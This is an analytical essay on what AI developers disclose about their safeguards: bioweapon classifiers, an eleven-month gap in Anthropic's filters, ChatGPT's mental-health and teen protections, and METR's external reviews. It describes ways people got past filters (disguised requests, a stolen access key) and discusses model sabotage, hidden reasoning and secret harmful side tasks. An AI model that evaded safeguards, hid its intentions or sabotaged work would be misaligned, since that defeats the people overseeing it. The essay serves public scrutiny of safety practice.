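The drop from 86% to 4.4% is informative because Anthropic gave both numbers. Developers often give only one. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had disclosed about models prominent in early 2025. OpenAI had reported dangerous capabilities both before and after mitigation for its model o1. Anthropic had reported only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1 but disclosed little else. In China, Alibaba had published basic post-mitigation tests of Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1.

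Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to set off the safeguards, then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
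| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Someone who stole both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, or got around their safeguards, would find o1 more useful, even though the two models look equally safe in the last column. The first column alone would make o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a stand-in for a true pre-mitigation test, and they describe their risk thresholds as arbitrary. All four models are now old, and the exercise is more useful for showing why readers need both numbers than for measuring how dangerous any of the models is.

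Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a more recent comparison because both came out of the same training. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, so on those tests the classifiers remove most of the advantage Fable 5 would otherwise have over Opus 4.8.

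These scores apply to undisguised requests, like those in a standard test. Someone who disguises a request well enough to avoid the classifiers gets an answer from the stronger model.

### What the other developers had published

AI Lab Watch compared four developers around August 2025, soon after they began to rely on safeguards. All four have since released more capable models, so the comparison shows only where they started.

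| Developer | What it had published about its biological safeguards | The blog's main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outline of its filters and evidence from attacks on them | No complete safety case |
| OpenAI | The same, in somewhat less depth | No complete safety case |
| Google DeepMind | Almost nothing | It didn't say that its filters block answers, or how robust they are |
| xAI | That it had "filters", and that the model answered 0% of harmful requests, or 1% with a jailbreak | It didn't say what the filters were, and the model answered direct questions about making sarin |

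xAI's figures were the best of the four on paper and the least believable. The author allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow, in which case the sarin answers would not count as failures. But then a reader would need to know which requests xAI had tested before the 0% meant anything.

None of the four had given much information about biologists' requests being wrongly refused or about whether the filters ran everywhere. One commenter under the post reported that Claude stopped in the middle of a sentence about a fictional galactic empire, just after the words "biological monitoring". He guessed that the genetically engineered characters in his story had triggered the filter. Anecdotes like his don't provide a false positive rate, but they show that filters inconvenience people who do no laboratory work.

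A filter also protects only models that run on the developer's computers. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the filter. The four companies published even less about this risk. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't say which attackers it could keep out. Google DeepMind claimed a modest level of security, and the author believed the claim but considered that level too low. xAI claimed it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which the author considered very implausible. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard didn't cover theft by many of its own employees. The company had added this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect, and the author presumed that it couldn't have met the earlier version.

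Meta was not in the comparison. For years people could download its main models and remove the safeguards, so the lack of pre-mitigation results for Llama 3.1 was more serious than it would have been for a competitor's model.

### Auditing what companies disclose

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI published in December 2025, scores twelve companies' written policies on catastrophic risk. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an earlier proposal by one of them. They supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation from the company's policy and their reasons, so that a company can see the basis for any score it wants to dispute.

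Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so at least half of the companies could have tripled their scores this way. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, it is hard to say what error rate is acceptable for a filter.

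SaferAI scored companies on what their policies promised, so a precise policy would score well even if the company ignored it, and good filters would not make up for a vague one. The researchers acknowledge this and that the scoring is subjective. They also found that some companies had weakened their policies over time, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a convenient one unless the company lists and explains its changes.

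Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The company listed the change near the beginning of its August risk report, which is how critics came to discuss it. One of them, thezvi, accepts that replacing experts is the main danger but worries about looking only at that.

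The research firm SemiAnalysis audited safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only results for a named model on a specific test, such as a test for harmful answers or resistance to jailbreaks. General statements that a company had tested a model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis found qualifying results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reports. Only nine releases had results available at or before launch. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind.

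The count doesn't measure how safe the models are, because the companies may have tested many of them without publishing the results. It also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026. SemiAnalysis published no comparable figure for American developers, whose percentage might also have been low if it had counted every small release. Its more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released any of the most capable models with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A company that published tests for two of the three would still fail this standard, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have at least published system cards or similar documents for some of their major releases.

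### Evidence from real users

Developers also publish accounts of the misuse they catch. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Five of the cases involved biology that could support weapons development. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users were practising scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic said it could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. In the same week, Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents (Capital FM, *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological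 weapons*, 2026).

Such cases prove that people try to get past safeguards, which laboratory tests can't prove, but they are much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic announced that it had "disrupted every operation in the report", but a company can only report the operations it finds. It can't estimate a false negative rate without knowing about the operations it missed. The misuse didn't involve Fable or the Mythos models, except in one case where somebody used a model's answers to train another model, so the report mostly concerns models that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

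A company also has to be looking. For eleven months, Anthropic was not looking at one large group of users.

### Eleven months without filters

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when it first released models with the filters, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with the models.

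According to The Next Web, it happened because engineers had created a setting for internal use that turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Many vendors' background checks would not have stopped even someone who wanted help with a known weapon, and Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

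The review is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the 378. A malicious applicant could have used a red-teaming job to gain access, because asking how to make a weapon would look like part of the work. A random sample of 30 contained no concerning transcripts, but at 95% confidence the full 378 could still contain as many as 34 or so. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. The review is also less reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed many harmful conversations.

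Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. thezvi is less confident that short conversations are safe, because someone stuck on a single step may need only one good answer.

### Why the test score could not reveal the gap

Suppose a share u of harmful requests never reaches a filter, and the filter misses a share m of those it examines. The share of all harmful requests that gets through is then u + (1 − u)m. Red-teamers who attack the filter measure m but learn nothing about u, however long they test.

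| Harmful requests that bypass the filter | Total missed if the filter misses 5% | Total missed if the filter misses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.3% |

If a tenth of harmful requests bypass the filter, making the filter ten times as accurate reduces the total missed by less than a third. That share, u, can be much larger than the share of all traffic that bypasses the filter, because people with bad intentions will look for an unfiltered route if they learn that one exists.

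Anthropic's usual records could not reveal the gap either. The setting turned off logging, so the unfiltered route produced no flags, just as it would have if 50,000 contractors had never asked anything dangerous. Two checks that require no skill at jailbreaking could have caught the problem. The company could have compared the number of requests its models answered with the number its filters examined, or sent a known harmful request down every route each day and checked that the filter blocked it.

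The gap concerned the simplest of the three things a company can mean when it says its filter works, which is that the filter exists and runs. Outsiders could not check even that. Around August 2025, about three months into the gap, AI Lab Watch wrote that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were "implemented all the time". SaferAI gave Anthropic the top score in its audit while the filters were still off. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, but that part was about automated research. In the section on weapons, Anthropic had not considered its human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

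Another gap in coverage appeared in spring 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters blocking them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. After separate incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

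### What disclosure gained and cost Anthropic

The disclosure corrected a rating Anthropic had published in February, which put the risk from known chemical and biological weapons at very low. Anthropic now says the rating should have been low, and that finding the gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Readers of the February report had no other way to learn that its rating was too favourable. Anthropic says it also wanted other developers to check their own systems for the same fault, which they can do without confidential information about Claude.

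thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, also called this one "a moderately positive update overall", assuming Anthropic hadn't left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but was surprised that the company revealed them all.

Other coverage was more critical. The Next Web put the unfiltered chats in its headline and called them the most serious thing in the document. On ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the changed rating as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most of the press had led with another part of the 186-page report. A company can therefore be accused of burying a failure that it disclosed in full.

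Disclosure also invites further questions. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked which models, period and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents. These are good questions, and the office could ask the first only because Anthropic had published the number of runs.

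No competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when The Next Web wrote about the report in August. As in Dye's model of silent managers, an outsider can't tell whether the other developers have complete coverage, have found a gap and not disclosed it, or have never checked. Anthropic now looks worse than its competitors on this point, although it is the only developer known to have checked. If customers and politicians judge Anthropic on that basis, the next developer to find its filters switched off will have a good reason to turn them back on without disclosing the lapse.

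## What AI companies publish about protections for vulnerable users

AI developers use filters against weapons misuse to protect the public from a small number of users. They also run safeguards to protect users themselves, including teenagers and people in a mental health crisis. These safeguards can fail without anyone trying to defeat them, for example when a chatbot agrees with a frightened man who says that aircraft are following him.

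On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. He gave little evidence. OpenAI published figures on 27 October. That same week Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, challenged Altman's claim in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. Adler wrote that if OpenAI believed it was ready, "it should prove it".

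Adler's team had dealt with the same problem in 2021, when a customer's role-playing game running on OpenAI's models kept producing sexual stories, some involving children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses, partly because users in poor mental health were becoming intensely attached to chatbots and the company had no safe way to manage this. Adler wanted to know what had changed. He called the new figures "a small step" and asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

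### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of conversation. A poor answer here means one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guides for ChatGPT's behavior.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
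| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor answers to real users | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor answers, as graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good answers in automated tests, before and after the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million were in each of the other groups in the table. Some people belong to more than one group.

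The first two rows describe ChatGPT's users. They don't measure a safeguard or show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT.

The third row comes closest to measuring how the safeguard performs in real use, but OpenAI published only the reductions, not the underlying rates. A 65% reduction could mean that poor answers fell from 10,000 to 3,500 per 100,000 answers in such conversations, or from 1,000 to 350.

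### Why the test scores are hard to compare

OpenAI's clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The two sets of results are difficult to reconcile. In the automated tests for psychosis and mania, the updated model gave poor answers 8% of the time. If the clinicians had applied the same standard to the same conversations, the 39% reduction they found would mean that GPT-4o gave poor answers only 13% of the time, compared with 73% for the August version of GPT-5. It is much more likely that the clinicians were stricter or graded different conversations.

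The largest improvements may also partly reflect how OpenAI chose its test cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of difficult conversations, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since the August model passed some of the tests, but the effect would be in the same direction.

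The addendum contains some evidence of this. Poor answers fell by 90% on the new mental health test and 95% on the new emotional reliance test, compared with 47% and 44% on two older self-harm tests, which OpenAI presumably built around the failures of earlier models. However, OpenAI had trained the update to do better in the two new areas, which would produce the same pattern. To its credit, the company also published results for 11 other categories, including extremism, where the updated model did slightly worse.

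### When clinicians disagree

Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

OpenAI did not publish the share of answers that clinicians rated poor, which readers need to judge how bad 71% agreement is. If two clinicians each rated half of the answers poor, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% would be a moderate improvement. If each rated a fifth of the answers poor, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71% would be barely better.

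The improvement could still be real despite the disagreement, because random grading errors affect both models and tend to make the difference between them look smaller than it is. Bias is a greater danger, because a clinician who knows which answers came from the new model may grade them more generously. OpenAI did not say whether it hid this from the clinicians. They also belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, and three former consumer protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that the clinicians' degree of independence was unclear.

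### What the figures cannot show

The weekly shares come from a detection system that makes mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that false positives are a problem when the target conversations are so rare, but it did not publish the system's error rates or say whether it had corrected the shares for them.

If 0.15% is the share of users that the system flags for suicidal planning, what OpenAI published is consistent with a true share of about 0.05%, or 400,000 people, and also with 0.25%, or 2 million people. The true share would be about 0.05% if the system catches 80% of the users it should flag and wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else. It would be 0.25% if the system catches half of the users it should flag and wrongly flags 0.025% of everyone else.

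None of the figures measures whether users were better off. OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT gave the answers its guides call for, but someone who gets the number of a crisis line may not use it. If the weekly shares fell, distressed users might have recovered, but they might also have moved to another chatbot or learned to avoid the words that trigger a warning.

Adler complained that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons needed to show whether things had improved. He was right about the weekly shares, which had no earlier figures, though OpenAI did compare the quality of the answers with earlier models. The company also warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". It has a good reason to improve a poor measure, but it could report the old and new measures together for a while. OpenAI did something similar when it also ran its two new tests on the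 August model.

### A year of new measures

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets ChatGPT notify a friend or relative chosen by an adult user, but gave no figures on efficacy. OpenAI launched the feature in May and published new test results the same month in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In October the Wall Street Journal reported other results, which Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises. All three sets of results below concern long conversations about suicide or self-harm.

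| Published | Conversations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Long ones that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail | Over 95% reliability |
| May 2026 | Long ones in which the danger becomes clear only gradually | Safe answers up by 50% |
| October 2026 | Long simulated ones | About 99% of answers followed OpenAI's policies, against 86% for an earlier model |

If the share of safe answers rose by 50% in May, it was at most 67% before, because it can't exceed 100%. At least a third of the earlier answers in that test were therefore unsafe, seven months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The May test was probably much harder, and OpenAI said it had designed the test around challenging cases. But readers can't rule out that ChatGPT had become less safe in between, because OpenAI didn't run the old test again or give the percentages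 behind the 50%.

Even if 99% of answers follow the policy, many long conversations could include one that breaks it. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 100 answers would have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, and many may be minor, so OpenAI would also need to report the share of conversations with a serious failure.

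OpenAI's most useful publication of 2026 is probably the set of test conversations it released in September with *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes how the test works. OpenAI generated 1,215 artificial conversations, a little over half of them about everyday difficulties and 28% about emergencies. For each conversation, two psychologists or psychiatrists independently wrote criteria for a good answer, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and a third reviewed the criteria. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the answers.

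Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, so the scores aren't an independent clinical validation. But because the test is open, outsiders can run it on any model with a different grader, which they couldn't do with the October 2025 tests. The drawback is that developers can also train on it.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. According to Digital Trends, a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies are better evidence of progress than OpenAI's own figures, but they also measure the models' answers rather than what happened to users.

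### Telling adults from teenagers

Altman's plan for erotic content also depended on keeping it away from children. OpenAI was building a system to estimate each user's age, and told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if their age was in doubt.

The public learned of the system's error rate through a leak, when The Wall Street Journal reported that it had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so a 12% error rate would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan for an erotic mode. The company shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

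OpenAI could reduce the 12% by treating more users of uncertain age as children, but that would restrict more adults. Some adults were already stuck in the teenage version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Parents and adult users will disagree about the right balance, and neither can argue their case properly without both error rates.

### Alerts that parents did not get

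OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Parents can link their account to their child's, and ChatGPT is supposed to alert them to signs of serious distress. In October, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called the product an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

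Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts often came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. OpenAI replied that linking two accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the testing might have finished before alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, but that none produced a timely alert, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*.

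The sample is small, but it may be large enough to reveal a serious problem. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, and the system sent timely alerts 40% of the time, the chance that it would fail on all six would be less than 5%. The testers could settle much of the dispute by publishing when they linked each account and when each conversation took place. OpenAI could publish how long linking usually takes and how quickly alerts follow. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents need to know about it, because they may already be worried when they link the accounts.

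On the same day, OpenAI published its first report on teenage use. OpenAI said that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. To show that the reminders work, OpenAI would need to report how often equally long conversations stop within five minutes without one. It could find out by delaying the reminder for randomly chosen users, which would carry little risk.

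### Instagram's teen safety tools

In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and academics at New York University and Northeastern University published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with several child safety groups. They had used test accounts to try a larger set of protections for teenagers, 47 of the safety tools that Meta had announced for Instagram.

| Result | Tools |
|---|---|
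| Worked as Meta had described | 8 |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 |
| Didn't work or no longer existed | 30 |

Some of the failures were simple. For example, a teenager could get round a block on searches about eating disorders by leaving out the space between two words.

Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because the researchers counted every tool equally, and a few that work, such as making accounts private by default, might matter more than 30 that don't. The researchers explained what they tested and how, so others could repeat the tests. Meta gave no figures in its reply, and outsiders would need its internal data to check the benefits it claimed.

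### What the lawsuits have made public

A court can order a company to hand over evidence it would rather keep private. In early 2026, a California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. Five of the first eight involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, also allege that OpenAI shortened its tests and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm, Platformer reports.

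Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

So far these cases seem to have produced accusations and extracts from conversations, but no internal study of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. That is reasonable, but the facts may not become public, because judges often let companies keep internal documents confidential before a trial, and the parties may settle before it begins.

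### Privacy, liability and research ethics

The security argument for secrecy is weak here, because nobody can exploit the fact that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. The main exception is the exact wording that triggers an alert, which a teenager could learn to avoid. Privacy, lawsuits and the ethics of research on people in distress are stronger reasons for secrecy.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish real conversations. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may also mention a job, an illness and a small town, and a neighbour could recognise them even after OpenAI had removed the name. Artificial conversations avoid this problem, but they may not resemble what distressed people write. Totals and error rates for large groups don't identify anyone, so privacy doesn't justify withholding them.

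Lawsuits give a company a reason to withhold even those. When OpenAI reported 65% fewer poor answers, it also revealed to plaintiffs that the earlier version had given nearly three times as many. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original was defective, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But in 1974 California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability, under which plaintiffs don't have to prove negligence. Strict product liability doesn't cover services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

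Claiming that a product is safe without publishing evidence is also legally risky, as the states' lawsuits show. A cautious lawyer might therefore understandably advise a company to say as little as possible about safety, good or bad, but this would leave parents with even less information.

Research ethics limits what a company can find out. The most direct way to learn whether a safeguard helps suicidal users would be to switch it off for a random half of them, which no ethics board should allow. When experts don't know which of two safeguards is better, a company could instead compare them, for example by showing some users a crisis line's number and others a button that calls it.

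A trial would need a manageable number of people. If 5% of distressed users need emergency psychiatric care within six months, and a better safeguard would reduce this to 4%, a trial with about 6,700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI estimates that it has well over a million such users a week. But researchers would need people's consent to follow them up, and would have to ask for it when those people were least able to consider it calmly. Researchers could ask users to volunteer in advance, while they are well, although the volunteers might differ from the people most at risk.

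### Tests that nobody may lawfully run

The law prevents most outsiders from directly testing safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In the US, it is illegal to generate such images deliberately, even to test whether a model will produce them. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), developers generally can't possess the images, and reporting hotlines can hold them but can't generate new ones to test a model. Law enforcement agencies can legally do both, but may lack the money or expertise.

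The reasons for these restrictions are very strong. The images can harm real children, since offenders use AI to create new pictures of past victims, and viewing them can traumatise testers. Kale and colleagues call the restrictions "ethical and necessary". But the restrictions also make it hard to verify a developer's claim that its image model is safe.

Some developers avoid such tests, and others test harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. The models could produce blonde people in glasses, although no training picture showed both. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might be able to combine them. Cretu and colleagues used glasses as a substitute for nudity and removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data. Their models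 could still produce children wearing glasses.

These experiments are a good reason to doubt a developer who says its model is safe because it removed abusive images from the training data. They are less useful for proving that a particular safeguard works, because a filter that stops one combination of harmless things may not stop a harmful one. Developers can lawfully test whether a model can produce adult nudity, and if it can't, the danger that it will combine nudity with pictures of children is much smaller. But people who can download a model can retrain it to add what the developer left out.

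Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions test models directly under secure conditions. In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal exemption that would let approved developers and child protection groups do this. These testers could publish how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, but never the images, so the public would have to trust their judgement of what counted as a success.

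## Checking evidence without publishing all of it

External reviewers can check evidence that a developer doesn't want to publish, but everyone else has to take the reviewers' judgement partly on trust. How much trust it deserves depends on what the reviewers saw, what they could ask, and who could change what they wrote. METR has documented these conditions for three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first two reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harm that a model might do on its own initiative, and the third concerned the danger of models automating research.

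### What METR saw and asked

The process was most elaborate in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team both its full draft and the version it planned to publish, along with a draft review by its own staff. The two sides discussed them in a shared Slack channel. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement depended on, including that Anthropic had told it everything essential about the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic answered every item, but METR is not allowed to publish the answers.

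False answers could have undermined the whole review, so METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the checklist. One interview is a weak check because, even if a fifth of the staff knew something that contradicted the answers, a randomly chosen employee would have an 80% chance of not knowing it. With ten interviews, the chance that none of the interviewees knew would fall to 11%.

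METR's written questions achieved more, because they led to a correction that a reviewer who saw only the finished document could not have prompted. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

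| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| Unpublished material METR received | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to the checklist | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, staff survey questions, monitoring results |
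| METR's view of the redactions | Justified on balance | Reasonable, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage | No redactions to judge |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Checked it before publication | Could redact it or veto publication | Could redact it or veto publication |
| METR's conclusion | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but not on the strength of Anthropic's evidence |

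### Who decides what stays secret

Anthropic makes the redactions and METR comments on them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says text is redacted if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. METR examines how much Anthropic has removed, whether its reasons are good, and whether the balance between secrecy and openness is fair. It also considers whether the hidden text matters to any of its disagreements with Anthropic. This last check is probably the most useful to readers, who can't tell whether a redaction hides a minor detail or the main evidence.

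In the first review, the only redactions that mattered to METR's judgement concerned the computing power used in training and the differences between models. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic did. Readers then knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on, though not the figures. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power.

METR read five redacted passages for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It corrected the stated reason for one redaction, suggesting that a passage Anthropic had removed for "public safety reasons" also protected the company's own security.

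But readers can't tell from a report's redactions whether other evidence was never included. During the same review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported at secretly completing harmful side tasks. METR disclosed this, and became slightly less worried about the model's performance in that experiment but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in others. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such private information in its report.

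### When the reviewer disagrees

Nobody arbitrates when METR and Anthropic disagree. They still disagreed on some points in October 2025, when Anthropic published its report along with METR's review and a review by its own staff. Anthropic wrote that the report's main team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have resolved some disagreements.

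Anthropic often revises its reports in response to criticism, so a reviewer's final list of faults is a poor guide to the original report. An earlier version of METR's first review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version listed three significant and nine minor. In the two later rounds, METR therefore published separate reviews of the original and revised texts. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original to readers, which is sensible because a company that fixes only the faults a reviewer finds may leave others in place.

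The best example of what a reviewer can find concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do so within three months, even with better supporting software. Five had first answered differently and, according to Anthropic, changed their minds when someone followed up with them. In March, METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

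For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. It told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to claim that none of the 16 believed it. The survey questions revealed a bigger problem, which was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". Anthropic would have counted the other 15 as saying no even if they had all thought there was a 45% chance.

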